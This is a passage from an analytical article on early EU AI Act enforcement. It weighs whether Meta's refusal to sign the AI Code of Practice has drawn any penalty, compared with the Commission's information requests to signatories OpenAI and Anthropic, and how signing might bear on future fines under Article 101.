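The Commission had not announced a fine under these powers against any of the three by that date.

### The cost of refusing so far

Four months into enforcement, there is no visible penalty for not signing the Code. The Commission's best-known cases concern two signatories, and it sent its copyright questions to companies chosen for reasons other than whether they had signed. The AI Office could have made an example of a non-signatory in August, when Meta disclosed an incident similar to OpenAI's.

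Refusing to sign may have drawbacks that are not public. The Commission has not published a list of the companies it sent requests to, so Meta may have received more than any signatory and answered them in private. A fair comparison would need the number of requests to each company, how detailed they were, and how long the answers took, and only the Commission has all of this information.

The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic do not show that signing brings trouble with regulators, either. Both companies develop some of the most capable models, and an office with few staff has good reason to start with them. Anthropic's models reached three organisations, and OpenAI's incident involved Hugging Face, a platform that much of the AI industry uses. The signatories also told the Commission a good deal, and officials can follow up only on what they know. Openness could therefore look like a disadvantage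 in the short run, but a company that hid an incident and was found out later would be in a worse position.

Politics may have affected the pace too. Soares reported that after the EU fined Google €890 million under another law, Donald Trump warned the EU of "a very big price". All three companies in the table are American, so a cautious Commission might move slowly against any of them, whatever they had signed.

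The lack of fines is unsurprising this early. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against several large platforms, including Meta's, but issued no fines in those early cases during the first year. Some groups want faster enforcement this time. According to Uuk, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in November to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where needed. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare. That criticism applies to signatories as much as to Meta, since the AI Office still has to find out whether companies that signed have kept their commitments.

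So far, the record fits the Commission's explanation better than the idea that it uses scrutiny as pressure. The Commission questioned companies with missing summaries, companies that had not answered, and two signatories whose documents it found inadequate. It did not question some developers it already knew well. If that pattern holds, Meta's exposure depends mostly on how much it tells the AI Office.

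The effect of signing on fines is untested. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and finds an infringement, Article 101 will require it to weigh the commitments they made. Its decision would give Meta the first indication of how much signing affects a fine.
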